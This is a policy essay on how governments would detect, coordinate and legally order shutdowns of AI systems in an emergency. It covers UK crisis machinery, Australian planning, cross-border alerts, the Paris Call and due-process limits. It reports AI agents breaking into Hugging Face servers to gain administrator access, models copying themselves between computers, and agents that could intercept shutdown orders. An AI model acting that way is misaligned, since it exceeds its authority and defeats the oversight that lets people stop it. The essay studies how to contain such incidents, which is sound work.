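COBR is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Officials normally meet there before ministers do, to work out what the ministers have to decide. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, advises on whether to convene COBR.

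Britain's thresholds are descriptions, unlike the numbers in China's cyber rules. Descriptions suit an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which disrupted hardly anyone's daily life and would rank low on its consequences alone. British officials could have ranked it higher because they also consider how novel and uncertain an event is and whether it has international dimensions. The drawback is that two departments can interpret the same description differently and lose hours arguing about it.

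The lowest tier of emergency response is poorly suited to AI incidents. The British system is built on local responders, but a fire brigade has no site to attend when AI agents attack from rented servers abroad. Hospitals and councils would deal with the damage, while a national body would have to deal with the cause from the start.

### Who leads, and when others take over

The lead department is usually the one responsible for policy in the affected area. For example, the Treasury leads on disruption to critical financial services, and the energy department leads on the power network. If AI agents attacked a bank on Friday and a power company on Saturday, the Treasury would start leading the response and the energy department would have a claim to lead it a day later, though neither specialises in AI.

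The Amber Book treats uncertainty about which department should lead as rare, arising for example when a fuel shortage turns into public disorder. Such uncertainty could become normal with AI agents that can attack any organisation on the internet. The manual has a good default for these cases. The Cabinet Office coordinates the response until the prime minister's office chooses a lead department, and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, acts as the senior official in charge until appointing someone else.

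A harder problem is that the lead department has to deal with both the cause of a crisis and its main impact. In an attack on hospitals, the health department can keep patients safe, but it can't find every running copy of the model responsible. It would be better for one permanent team to be responsible for stopping the AI system, whatever it attacks, and for the department that knows the sector to handle the damage.

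Handovers also take time. Suppose a company's report goes in turn to a regulator, the National Cyber Security Centre, the lead department, the Cabinet Office, a COBR meeting of officials and a COBR meeting of ministers, and each takes two hours. Ministers would decide after 12 hours. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. Sending the report to everyone at once would save most of that time, as would letting officials ask the company for a narrow restriction while ministers gather. Only a minister could give a binding direction under Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so one would have to be on call every night.

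### Contacts, expertise and secrets

The Cabinet Office's National Security Watchkeepers monitor public sources around the clock. They could have seen Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but not OpenAI's internal alerts from the previous weeks. British planners distinguish a "rising tide" crisis, which gives days or months of warning, from a "rapid onset" one. The break-in was a rapid onset crisis for everyone except OpenAI, for which it could have been a rising tide. Early reports from companies can turn a rapid onset crisis into a rising tide, provided someone is on duty to receive them.

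For scientific advice, COBR can call on the government's chief scientific adviser, who chairs a group of experts during emergencies. The manual's list of chief advisers also includes a medical officer and a veterinary officer, but nobody who specialises in AI. The nearest is a national technology adviser, who belongs to a wider group of senior analysts. The AI Security Institute can fill much of this gap, since it has more than 100 technical specialists. Its staff will be most useful when they have already tested the model, because they can compare the company's account with their own findings.

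Department leads must make sure that their staff have the right security clearances and computer access. COBR can also invite people from outside central government, but the engineer who best understands a runaway model may work in San Francisco and have no British clearance, which could keep them out of ministers' discussions. The company may also not want officials from several departments reading its training methods. Governments could clear a few people at each large developer in advance and agree on confidentiality terms with the company.

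### The October 2026 plan for AI agents

On 12 October the British government announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. This is a fair criticism of the three tiers, which work best when an emergency starts in one place and grows.

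Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" on the plan with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In the statement, Narayan did not say which of them would lead, or give a budget, staff numbers or a starting date. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance oversees the wider AI work and reports to the prime minister, and it could decide which body leads.

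Britain has some of the staff it needs to investigate AI incidents. In two pilot programmes, government cyber experts used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. These experts could help to read an incident's logs, a task METR's investigators could not have completed in the time they had without AI. But finding flaws in the government's own code is easier than working out what somebody else's agents are doing, and the same staff would have to protect government systems during an attack.

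### Whether Australia should make AI a named hazard

Australia organises its crisis framework by hazard, with a designated leader, coordinating arrangements and a national plan for each. For a cyber incident, the minister for cybersecurity is in charge, Home Affairs officials coordinate the work and a national cyber response plan sets out what to do. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within this framework. Grundy and Sadler point out, in a Strategist article republished by Open Forum, that AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of the listed hazards.

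Grundy and Sadler want the government to add AI to the list and write a crisis plan for it. Their most practical argument is that AI developers, data-centre operators and safety researchers are mostly strangers to Australia's emergency managers, who bring agencies and companies together through the National Coordination Mechanism. A plan would put the two groups in touch before a crisis and settle who can authorise each step, from restricting a model to isolating the systems it has reached. It would also cover what happens to essential services that depend on the model.

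They also want practical lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, and regular exercises through the National Emergency Management Agency.

The argument against naming AI as a separate hazard is that AI is often a cause of damage rather than a type of damage. If a criminal used a chatbot to help start an epidemic, Australia would want its health officials in charge, and a separate AI leader could get in their way. Officials may not know at first that AI was involved. A model that copies itself from server to server is different, because the emergency is the AI system itself.

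Listing AI as a hazard would therefore work best with a rule that, in shared cases, the AI team stops the system and the usual department leads on everything else. Australia could write the contact list and the authorisations now, even without listing AI as a hazard.

### How 24 countries compare

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries, including Britain, Australia, the United States and China, on 22 indicators. It covers AI governance in general but includes several measures of incident response. For each indicator, researchers answered up to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers put the country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D.

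The study describes countries in the top two tiers, S and A, as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table lists the main conditions for reaching tier A on the indicators most closely related to incident response.

| Indicator | Main conditions for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An official body that monitors AI risks, a risk report, and regular updates or warnings | About two-thirds |
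| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI; coordination, review or recovery; and an exercise or real response | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and a sharing agreement or joint warning or guidance | Under 30% |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty and a record of handling a real incident | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment | A way to suspend or withdraw systems, and a real case of a restriction or suspension | About a fifth |

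About 16 of the 24 countries have stable monitoring of AI risks, but only about five have comparable control over deployment. High-income countries were better prepared overall. Qiao and colleagues chart each country's tiers but don't calculate overall scores or rank the countries, which is sensible because the tiers measure very different things.

The researchers relied on public documents, mostly laws and official announcements, up to 31 August 2026. A "no" means they found no evidence, so a country with a secret plan or a closed exercise could look unprepared. The American framework for testing frontier models, which the administration decided not to publish, is an example of what this method can miss. The researchers also chose countries partly based on how much public information was available, so the results may not hold for more secretive ones.

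The method can also rate a country too highly. A country with a written AI emergency plan, a coordination rule and a single exercise since 2024 would reach tier A for emergency response, even if the exercise had gone badly. An emergency plan earns credit only if it covers AI. Britain's general manual might therefore earn none, although ministers would use it in an AI emergency, while China's national plan might count because it mentions AI security once. Better evidence would be how long officials took to reach the right company and confirm that a system had stopped.

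The study has some independence, since one of its three leaders works at the University of Cambridge. But staff from organisations including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed, and China is one of the countries assessed. Outsiders can at least check the results against the published criteria.

### Exercises between agencies

An exercise can show whether officials would follow a plan. The Cabinet Office has a team that runs exercises and red-team tests, in which colleagues look for weaknesses in a plan. The comparative study records whether countries held exercises with AI scenarios, but not what they learned from them. It is more useful to know what problems officials had, such as the difficulty of communicating securely in RAND's exercise, because an agency can work on them before the next exercise.

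Qiao and colleagues suggest learning from public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise that tested how countries would share information, mobilise staff and coordinate across borders during a disease outbreak. An AI version should withhold the country of origin, which health officials usually know in an outbreak. The players would see only the attack and have to find out whose agents were behind it.

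The organisers could also change the lead department halfway through and give a vital document to someone whose colleagues lack clearance to read it. Afterwards they should publish how long each handover took, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Who warns whom across borders

Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Finnish hospital's server. The developer could warn the hospital, the Finnish government or its own government, which could then warn Finland. Warning the hospital directly is fastest, but the developer may not know who owns the server, and the hospital may mistake a stranger's email for fraud. The developer should therefore warn both the hospital and Finland's national computer emergency team, which can vouch for the message. The team would need to know whether the agents are still running, which addresses and stolen passwords they are using, and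 whom to call at the developer.

If the hospital notices the attack first, the warning has to get from the hospital to the developer, but the hospital may not know whose agents are involved, just as Hugging Face didn't. A government could send the same technical clues to every large developer and ask each one to check them against its logs. To avoid spreading the stolen passwords further, it could send only their hashes, which are scrambled versions that a developer can compare with its own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face also compared credentials to confirm the link in July.

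Some channels for such messages already exist. Many national computer emergency teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association, or its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT. Britain and Canada also renewed an AI security partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will focus on sharing information about frontier AI risks and capabilities, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Staff who know each other from an exchange will find it easier to call outside office hours, but the announced aims don't include a deadline for incident warnings.

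### The Paris Call

The broadest recent promise on shared alerts is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which President Emmanuel Macron's office published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The difference may be because the declaration stays open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed.

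The signatories commit themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and call rapid alerts essential. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and it is right about alerts, because nobody has to send a particular warning to a particular office by a particular time.

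It is stronger in what it covers than in how firmly it binds the parties. The information to be shared includes "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so it would cover near misses that the American state laws leave out. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to warn officials when a company decides to wait until its own investigation ends.

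The signatories could make the alerts work without a new treaty by exchanging the names of officials on call, agreeing on a one-page form and setting a deadline of a few hours for a first warning. Qiao and colleagues similarly recommend common reporting fields, specialist contacts in each country and agreed criteria for escalating an incident. A joint exercise would soon show whether the contacts can be reached.

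### Without the United States and China

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures partly make up for the American absence, since both companies can warn foreign governments themselves. But Google and Meta, which also had AI break-ins in 2026, have made no such promise. A company also cannot replace its government, which can demand records from a silent developer and may have intelligence the developer lacks.

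Britain depends on American cooperation even before an incident. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. If that access ended, British officials might not examine a model until after it had carried out an attack.

China's absence from the Paris Call matters most for open-weight models, since the best of them are Chinese. If one of these models attacked a signatory's hospitals from a local data centre, the signatory could stop those machines. It would still want to ask the Chinese developer whether other users had seen the same behaviour, but the Paris Call provides no contact for such questions.

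China has supported similar ideas elsewhere. The chair's statement from its July 2026 AI conference called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". That month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Two separate groups could adopt different incident scales and forms. Countries that belong to both would then have to report incidents twice, and those outside the groups might not be told about incidents.

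Sharing a technical warning requires much less trust than signing a treaty. A government can tell a rival that attacks on hospitals are coming from certain internet addresses without revealing how it found out or handing over an AI model. National computer emergency teams could start with warnings of this kind and agree on a format for them before an incident occurs.

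## Speed against due process

With the right contacts, an official can reach a developer within minutes. The official then has to choose between asking for the company's side of the story and ordering it to stop. Due process is the fair treatment that the law owes people and companies when the government takes something from them. It has five parts:

- notice of what the government has done or plans to do
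- reasons, with enough of the evidence to answer them
- a chance to answer
- a decision by someone independent of the officials who want the order
- a remedy if the order turns out to be wrong

Most people in this debate would give a company at least some of these protections, but they disagree about which ones can wait until after the order and for how long.

### The case for acting first

The argument for stopping a system before hearing the company has three premises:

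1. An AI system can do harm faster than officials can hold a hearing.
2. Notice or an open hearing can make the danger worse.
3. The harm may be permanent, while a company can switch a suspended model back on.

The speed of the Hugging Face break-in supports the first premise. But most of the delay that summer came earlier, in the weeks between OpenAI's first warning signs and its decision to stop the test. A two-hour call to the company does little harm if officials learn of an incident weeks late, though two hours can matter a great deal during an attack. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to skip a long hearing, but only occasionally a reason to act without calling the company first.

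Secrecy matters because a notice could tip off a criminal who is using the model, and an open hearing about a jailbreak could show others how to do it. Closed hearings solve most of this problem. A newer problem is that an AI agent with access to a company's email could read a shutdown order before the staff do, so officials should deliver such orders by phone to a named person.

Suspending an AI system can permanently harm the business that runs it, even if the model itself is unharmed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) applies American due process law to hypothetical AI systems with legal rights of their own. It finds that the law would allow a suspension that keeps the system's weights and state in almost every scenario relevant to safety, while permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The distinction between temporary and permanent harm also matters for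 today's companies, because a start-up whose only product is offline for a month may not survive, even though the stored model loses nothing.

### The case against acting first

Opponents rely on four premises:

1. Evidence is weakest in the first hours.
2. Officials can misuse a power to stop a company's product, or threaten to use it.
3. A mistaken order harms users who have done nothing wrong.
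4. Emergency powers tend to become normal.

Early evidence of a danger can be thin. In March 1989, after an anonymous phone threat, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found traces of cyanide in two grapes from Chile and kept the country's fruit off the American market for several days. Inspectors found no more poisoned fruit. AI incidents have another source of error, because companies gain attention when their models look dangerous. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

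The FDA could fairly defend acting quickly on the grounds that a third grape might have killed someone, and that officials cannot wait for good evidence while people are eating the fruit. But the need for speed does not justify making the first order the broadest one.

The risk of misuse is real, since a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A threat can also secure compliance without any order, and then no court reviews it. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act answer that officials already improvise with other laws. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to a news report republished by his office. However, a new law with careful limits would restrain officials only if it also stopped them from using export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise they could choose whichever law had fewer safeguards.

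Harm to users was an early concern about the federal bill. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned businesses that a shutdown could interrupt their work. CyberScoop's commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s government design for encrypting phone calls while keeping a spare key for investigators. A researcher found a way to defeat the government's access, and the project failed. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company's staff can carry out a shutdown order by hand, without a secret government channel into the model.

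There is strong evidence that broad emergency powers become normal. At a recent Supreme Court hearing, Justice Elena Kagan counted 43 national emergencies then in force, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many such powers have become "near-blank checks", in a chapter summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

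Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse of US emergency powers before 2019, apart from uses of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law invoked to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. Those decades of restraint are somewhat reassuring, but a legislature still cannot judge a power by how its first holders behave, because a later president will inherit it.

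Some narrow powers have been used rarely. In 2011 Congress gave the FDA the power to suspend food plants, and the agency first used it almost two years later. That power depends on whether food is likely to make people seriously ill, which a laboratory can test. By contrast, the president decides what counts as a national emergency. AI shutdown powers could end up being used rarely or often, depending on how closely their triggers resemble the food rule.

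### Kevin Frazier's objections and the replies

In October 2026, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made two different arguments against loosely written shutdown powers. In one, the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them is justified.

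This criticism applies to some parts of the federal bill more than others. The bill is clear about who decides but vaguer about what an order would shut off. The bill is weakest on when the power applies, because most of its triggers can be met without any harm.

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Better-drafted laws would not fully answer this objection, because it concerns how people behave when they are afraid. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Declaring an emergency might therefore make an official popular even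 if none existed.

A lecture published by LawAI, a legal research institute, lists five ways AI will concentrate power in the White House, beginning with emergency powers claimed during AI crises.

The best reply to Frazier is that officials will act in a crisis anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the federal bill's sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If Congress doesn't define a shutdown power, officials can use general emergency and trade laws, which give the company fewer rights. This answers the Lawfare article well, because Congress could settle all three questions in the statute. It answers the Cato article less well, because even a well-drafted law can make officials more willing to use the power.

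Other supporters argue from trust. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", in coverage republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The analogy is imperfect because drivers control their own brakes, while the bill would let someone outside the company stop its model. Mike Litvinenko, who runs a technology company, makes a sounder argument in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. He says laboratories need their own emergency stop but should not be the only ones with that power. A company has commercial reasons to keep its model running, and the people it endangers have no say.

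Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, replies that the bill would give the government sweeping power and seriously harm competition and security. The extent of that harm depends on what triggers the power, because investors can tolerate a power that officials use once a decade more easily than one they use every year.

The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* quotes the law professor Babette Boliek: "emergency power is not the same as power to address a serious problem." An emergency is sudden and leaves no time for long-term planning, as when a model is attacking hospitals now. The possibility that AI will one day escape human control is a serious problem, but Congress has had time to legislate on it. Frazier's Cato argument is persuasive when officials use emergency powers against that long-term problem, and much less so when an attack has started.

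### What American law allows before a hearing

The US Constitution does not always require a hearing first. The Supreme Court set out the main test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped paying disability benefits to George Eldridge after an exchange of letters but without a hearing, and the Court held that the hearing could come later. To decide what process someone is due, and when, judges weigh:

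- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

One reason Eldridge lost was that people who eventually won their cases received all the payments they had missed. A dissenting judge pointed out that this came too late for the Eldridge family, whose lender had already foreclosed on their home. An AI company that won its case might not be compensated at all, because the federal bill's review process doesn't provide for compensation.

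The test gives mixed results for an AI shutdown. The government's interest is very strong if lives are at stake. The company's interest is mostly financial, though it may be worth billions of dollars. The risk of a mistake is high in the first hours, and the company holds the logs that could reveal one, so even a short conversation with the company is unusually valuable. A court would probably allow an immediate order against a serious, imminent danger but insist on a prompt hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court took this approach in a 1979 case about a racehorse trainer whom New York had suspended after a drug test on a horse, ruling that the state could act first but had to offer a prompt hearing once the suspension began.

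Customers would have weaker due process rights than the developer. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. A hospital that lost its AI system because of an order to the developer would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing either.

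Several American laws set deadlines for action before a hearing.

| Power | What the decision-maker must find | First challenge | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an aviation certificate immediately | An air-safety emergency that needs immediate action | The holder has 48 hours to ask a separate board whether there is an emergency; the board has five days to rule | The board decides the full appeal within 60 days |
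| Suspend a food plant's registration | A reasonable probability that its food will cause serious illness or death | Informal hearing within two business days, unless both sides agree otherwise | The FDA reviews the plant's correction plan within 14 days of receiving it |
| Issue a temporary restraining order without notice | Immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard | The other side can ask the judge to end it on two days' notice | The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it |

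#### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate of a pilot, an airline or an aircraft design. The review board in the table, the National Transportation Safety Board, is independent of the FAA. If the board finds no emergency, the suspension order is paused during the appeal.

The FAA can ground a whole type of aircraft by issuing an emergency order to every operator without notice. It did this with the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Other countries had already grounded the plane. The FAA had waited for evidence linking the crashes, and it issued the order after new satellite data provided some. The order had no expiry date and lasted 20 months.

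The grounding of January 2024 was much shorter. The day after the Alaska Airlines blowout, the FAA grounded 171 similar 737 MAX 9s. It approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, and airlines could return each plane to service once it passed. Engineers knew which part had failed and could check it on the other planes.

#### Food plants

The FDA first suspended a food plant in November 2012, after salmonella linked to peanut butter from Sunland, a New Mexico company, had made 42 people ill in 20 states. Only the head of the FDA, not a local inspector, can sign such an order. The hearing takes place within the FDA, which makes it faster but less independent than the aviation board's review.

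Sunland had begun recalling products two months before the suspension, so officials had plenty of evidence when they acted. The company went bankrupt the following year. The suspension was not the only cause, because the recall and the outbreak had already damaged the company, but a company that has run out of money gets little benefit from a right to reopen.

#### Where AI differs

An AI agency could copy these deadlines, but it would find it harder to make good decisions in time. A laboratory can test peanut butter for salmonella in a few days, and a mechanic can check a panel. A model may behave well in a hundred tests and badly in the next one, and regulators haven't agreed on what failure rate makes a model unsafe. At a hearing two days after the order, both sides might be unable to prove their case.

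Delay is also more dangerous with AI than with aircraft, because an AI system could copy itself to other computers while its developer prepares an answer. The effects of an order are harder to predict too, since a developer may not know which hospitals depend on its model, whereas airlines know which flights they will have to cancel.

A mistaken suspension is easier to reverse in AI than in food production or aviation. A developer can often restart a model within hours, while a food plant has to throw away its stock and an airline has to bring back planes and crews from wherever they stopped. That is a reason to accept a lower standard of proof for suspending a model for a few hours, provided somebody is ready to end the suspension.

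### Free speech and property

An order to shut down a chatbot may restrict speech, a problem that food and aircraft orders do not raise. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before a court has found it unlawful, is unconstitutional. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if a model has no rights of its own, its developer can argue that training it involves editorial choices, and its users can claim a right to receive information.

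When a court decides whether an order violates free speech, the reason for the order matters more than the kind of product. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution, although the closure also stopped the sale of books. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the government's concern about data was not an objection to what users posted. For similar reasons, courts would probably uphold an order to stop agents that are breaking into servers, but they would almost certainly strike down an order to stop a chatbot because it gives unwelcome answers about an election.

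Blocking answers that explain how to attack a computer is harder to justify, because the restriction depends on the content. The government would need to show that the danger is grave and that the block closely fits it. The block could attract more scrutiny than a full shutdown because it singles out a subject, even though narrow restrictions are usually easier to defend.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and therefore puts protected expression at risk. The concern applies even to orders that appear unrelated to speech, because an official may issue one to punish a company for its opinions. To prove retaliation, the company has to prove the official's motive. Written reasons from the day of the order make it harder for the official to invent a false explanation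 later.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. An AI law could follow this model by making every order lapse unless the government asks a judge to confirm it within a few days. A small developer that can't afford a lawsuit would still get a judge's decision.

Property law protects companies less. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials commandeered a data centre to run their own software, they would have to pay for it. When officials only forbid a use, courts consider the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and owners often lose. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically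 a taking that required compensation.

Emergencies make compensation even less likely. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected claims from oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed to keep Japanese forces from using them. A developer whose model was attacking hospitals would have a poor claim, and a customer that had done nothing wrong would also struggle to win compensation. If Congress wants either to be compensated for a mistaken order, it should write that into the statute.

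### Which safeguards cause delay

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Delay before the order | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short consultation | Factual mistakes and needlessly broad orders | Up to two hours | The company may stall |
| Second signature | Haste and personal motives | Minutes, if the second person is on call | Both people may answer to the same politician |
| Automatic expiry | Orders that outlast the danger | None | Officials may renew by habit, or an order may lapse during an attack |
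| Court review within days | Unlawful or baseless orders | None | Judges may defer too much to secret evidence |
| Compensation | Careless orders, and losses for innocent users | None | Officials may hesitate when they should act |
| Published reasons | Orders that nobody can check | None, if details can follow later | They may reveal an unfixed flaw |
| Stricter tests for stronger orders | Full shutdowns on thin evidence | Some, while officials gather proof | Officials may describe a shutdown as something milder |

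Four of the seven safeguards cause no delay, so a legislature can adopt them even if it accepts the whole case for acting first.

A short consultation should have a fixed time limit. The official could ask whether the company disputes the facts, whether a narrower step would work, and who would be hurt if the model stopped. An hour is enough for those questions, and if the company doesn't answer by then, the official can proceed.

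How much a second signature protects a company depends on who signs. Australia requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree before the government takes over a company's systems. This guards against haste, but not against a government that wants to punish a critic. A judge would be more independent. American federal judges already approve search warrants by phone, at night if necessary, and could approve a full shutdown the same way.

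Automatic expiry of emergency powers works better than a legislature's power to cancel them. In June 2020 both houses of Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's Covid emergency, but the governor claimed the right to veto their resolution, Reason reported. The state's supreme court agreed. Voters then amended the constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. This shifted the burden of winning support from the governor's opponents to the governor.

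The Cato Institute recommends similar limits of about 20 days for national emergencies and 90 days for new declarations under IEEPA, unless Congress approves them. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers* describes model legislation that combines expiry dates with a requirement that orders be narrow and serve a compelling purpose.

An expiry date can also end a response too early. Schwab (2026) imagines tornadoes and a breached dam in Kentucky, where a governor's emergency lasts 30 days unless the legislature meets and extends it. The legislature is part-time, and without an extension the state's response and the federal help would stall. For AI orders, a judge would be better than a legislature at approving extensions, because a judge can rule in a day. A seven-day limit would allow enough time to gather evidence. The government should have to show stronger evidence at each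 renewal, because otherwise it could keep a model offline for a year by renewing the order every week on the same evidence.

Congress could put an expiry date on the power as well as on each order. Laws without such dates tend to stay on the books, according to a Lawfare article about AI policy experiments. If a shutdown law expired after five years unless renewed, its supporters would have to show Congress how officials had used it. This would partly answer Frazier's fear that the power will become normal. But a divided Congress might let a useful power lapse.

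The government should give the company its reasons with the order, even if they fill only half a page. It can publish a version a few days later, leaving out details of any unfixed flaw. The law should classify orders by their practical effect, so that the stricter shutdown test applies to any order that takes a model away from most of its users, whatever the order's legal form. The June order against Anthropic's models, for example, was formally a licence requirement.

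### One order, hour by hour

Suppose thousands of businesses use a model that its developer hosts. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a security firm tells the government that agents running on the model are breaking into hospital computer systems. Officials can't tell which customers' accounts are responsible, so they consider suspending the model for everyone. The table shows how a suspension order would proceed under two designs.

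| Hour | Consult first | Act first, review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The warning arrives | The warning arrives |
| 1 | The developer receives the evidence and a draft order; the model keeps running | A second official signs; the developer receives the order with brief reasons and stops the model |
| 4 | The developer searches its logs | The developer hands over its logs |
| 12 | The developer gives its answer | Outside experts check the logs |
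| 13 | The official issues the order or drops it | The model is still off |
| 24 | If the official issued the order, the model is off | A judge hears both sides by video |
| 30 | The developer can start a court case | The judge confirms, narrows or cancels the order |

In this example, a real attack would cost its victims $3 million an hour until the model stops, and a suspension costs customers $1 million an hour. If the warning is right, the developer needs until hour 48 to remove the agents and restart. If the warning is wrong, perhaps because the security firm mistook an authorised test for an attack, the logs will show the mistake. The official then drops the draft order at hour 13 under the first design, and the judge cancels the order at hour 30 under the second.

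| | Consult first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack: loss to victims | 13 hours, $39m | 1 hour, $3m |
| Real attack: loss to customers | 35 hours, $35m | 47 hours, $47m |
| False alarm: loss to customers | None | 29 hours, $29m |

If the attack is real, acting first saves victims $36 million and costs customers an extra $12 million, for a net gain of $24 million. If the alarm is false, acting first costs $29 million. On these figures, officials should act first only if the chance of a real attack is above 29/53, or about 55%.

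A faster review would justify acting first at a much lower probability. If the judge ruled at hour 10 instead of hour 30, a false alarm would cost customers $9 million, and acting first would be better at any probability above 9/33, or 27%. A government that wants to act on weaker evidence should therefore pay for judges and technical experts who can work on a Friday night.

Officials should also be free to correct an order before the judge rules. If the official learned from the logs at hour 4 which accounts were responsible and narrowed the order to them at hour 5, everyone else would lose four hours of service. That would cost $4 million, whether the judge heard the case that night or the following week.

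Whether officials consult the developer first or act immediately, most of the harm from a mistake falls on people who have no part in the procedure. If officials consult first and the attack is real, hospitals and patients suffer during the 12 hours in which the developer prepares its answer. Acting immediately on a false alarm harms the developer's customers, who probably have no right to a hearing. The developer loses revenue and perhaps some customers, but it is the only one of these groups with a lawyer in the proceedings.

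Officials have reason to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, because a missed attack would be on the front pages, while the cost of a false alarm would be spread over thousands of businesses. Without correction, they will tend to order more than they should. Compensation would make the government take those losses into account, but American law rarely provides it. Chilean growers and their importers sought more than $200 million over the two grapes, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because the law protects officials' policy judgements from such suits.

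A statute could compensate customers whenever a judge cancels a shutdown order, or only when officials had no reasonable grounds for it. The narrower rule would give officials less reason to hesitate in a real emergency, but a clinic that cancelled a day of appointments because of a reasonable mistake by officials would get nothing.
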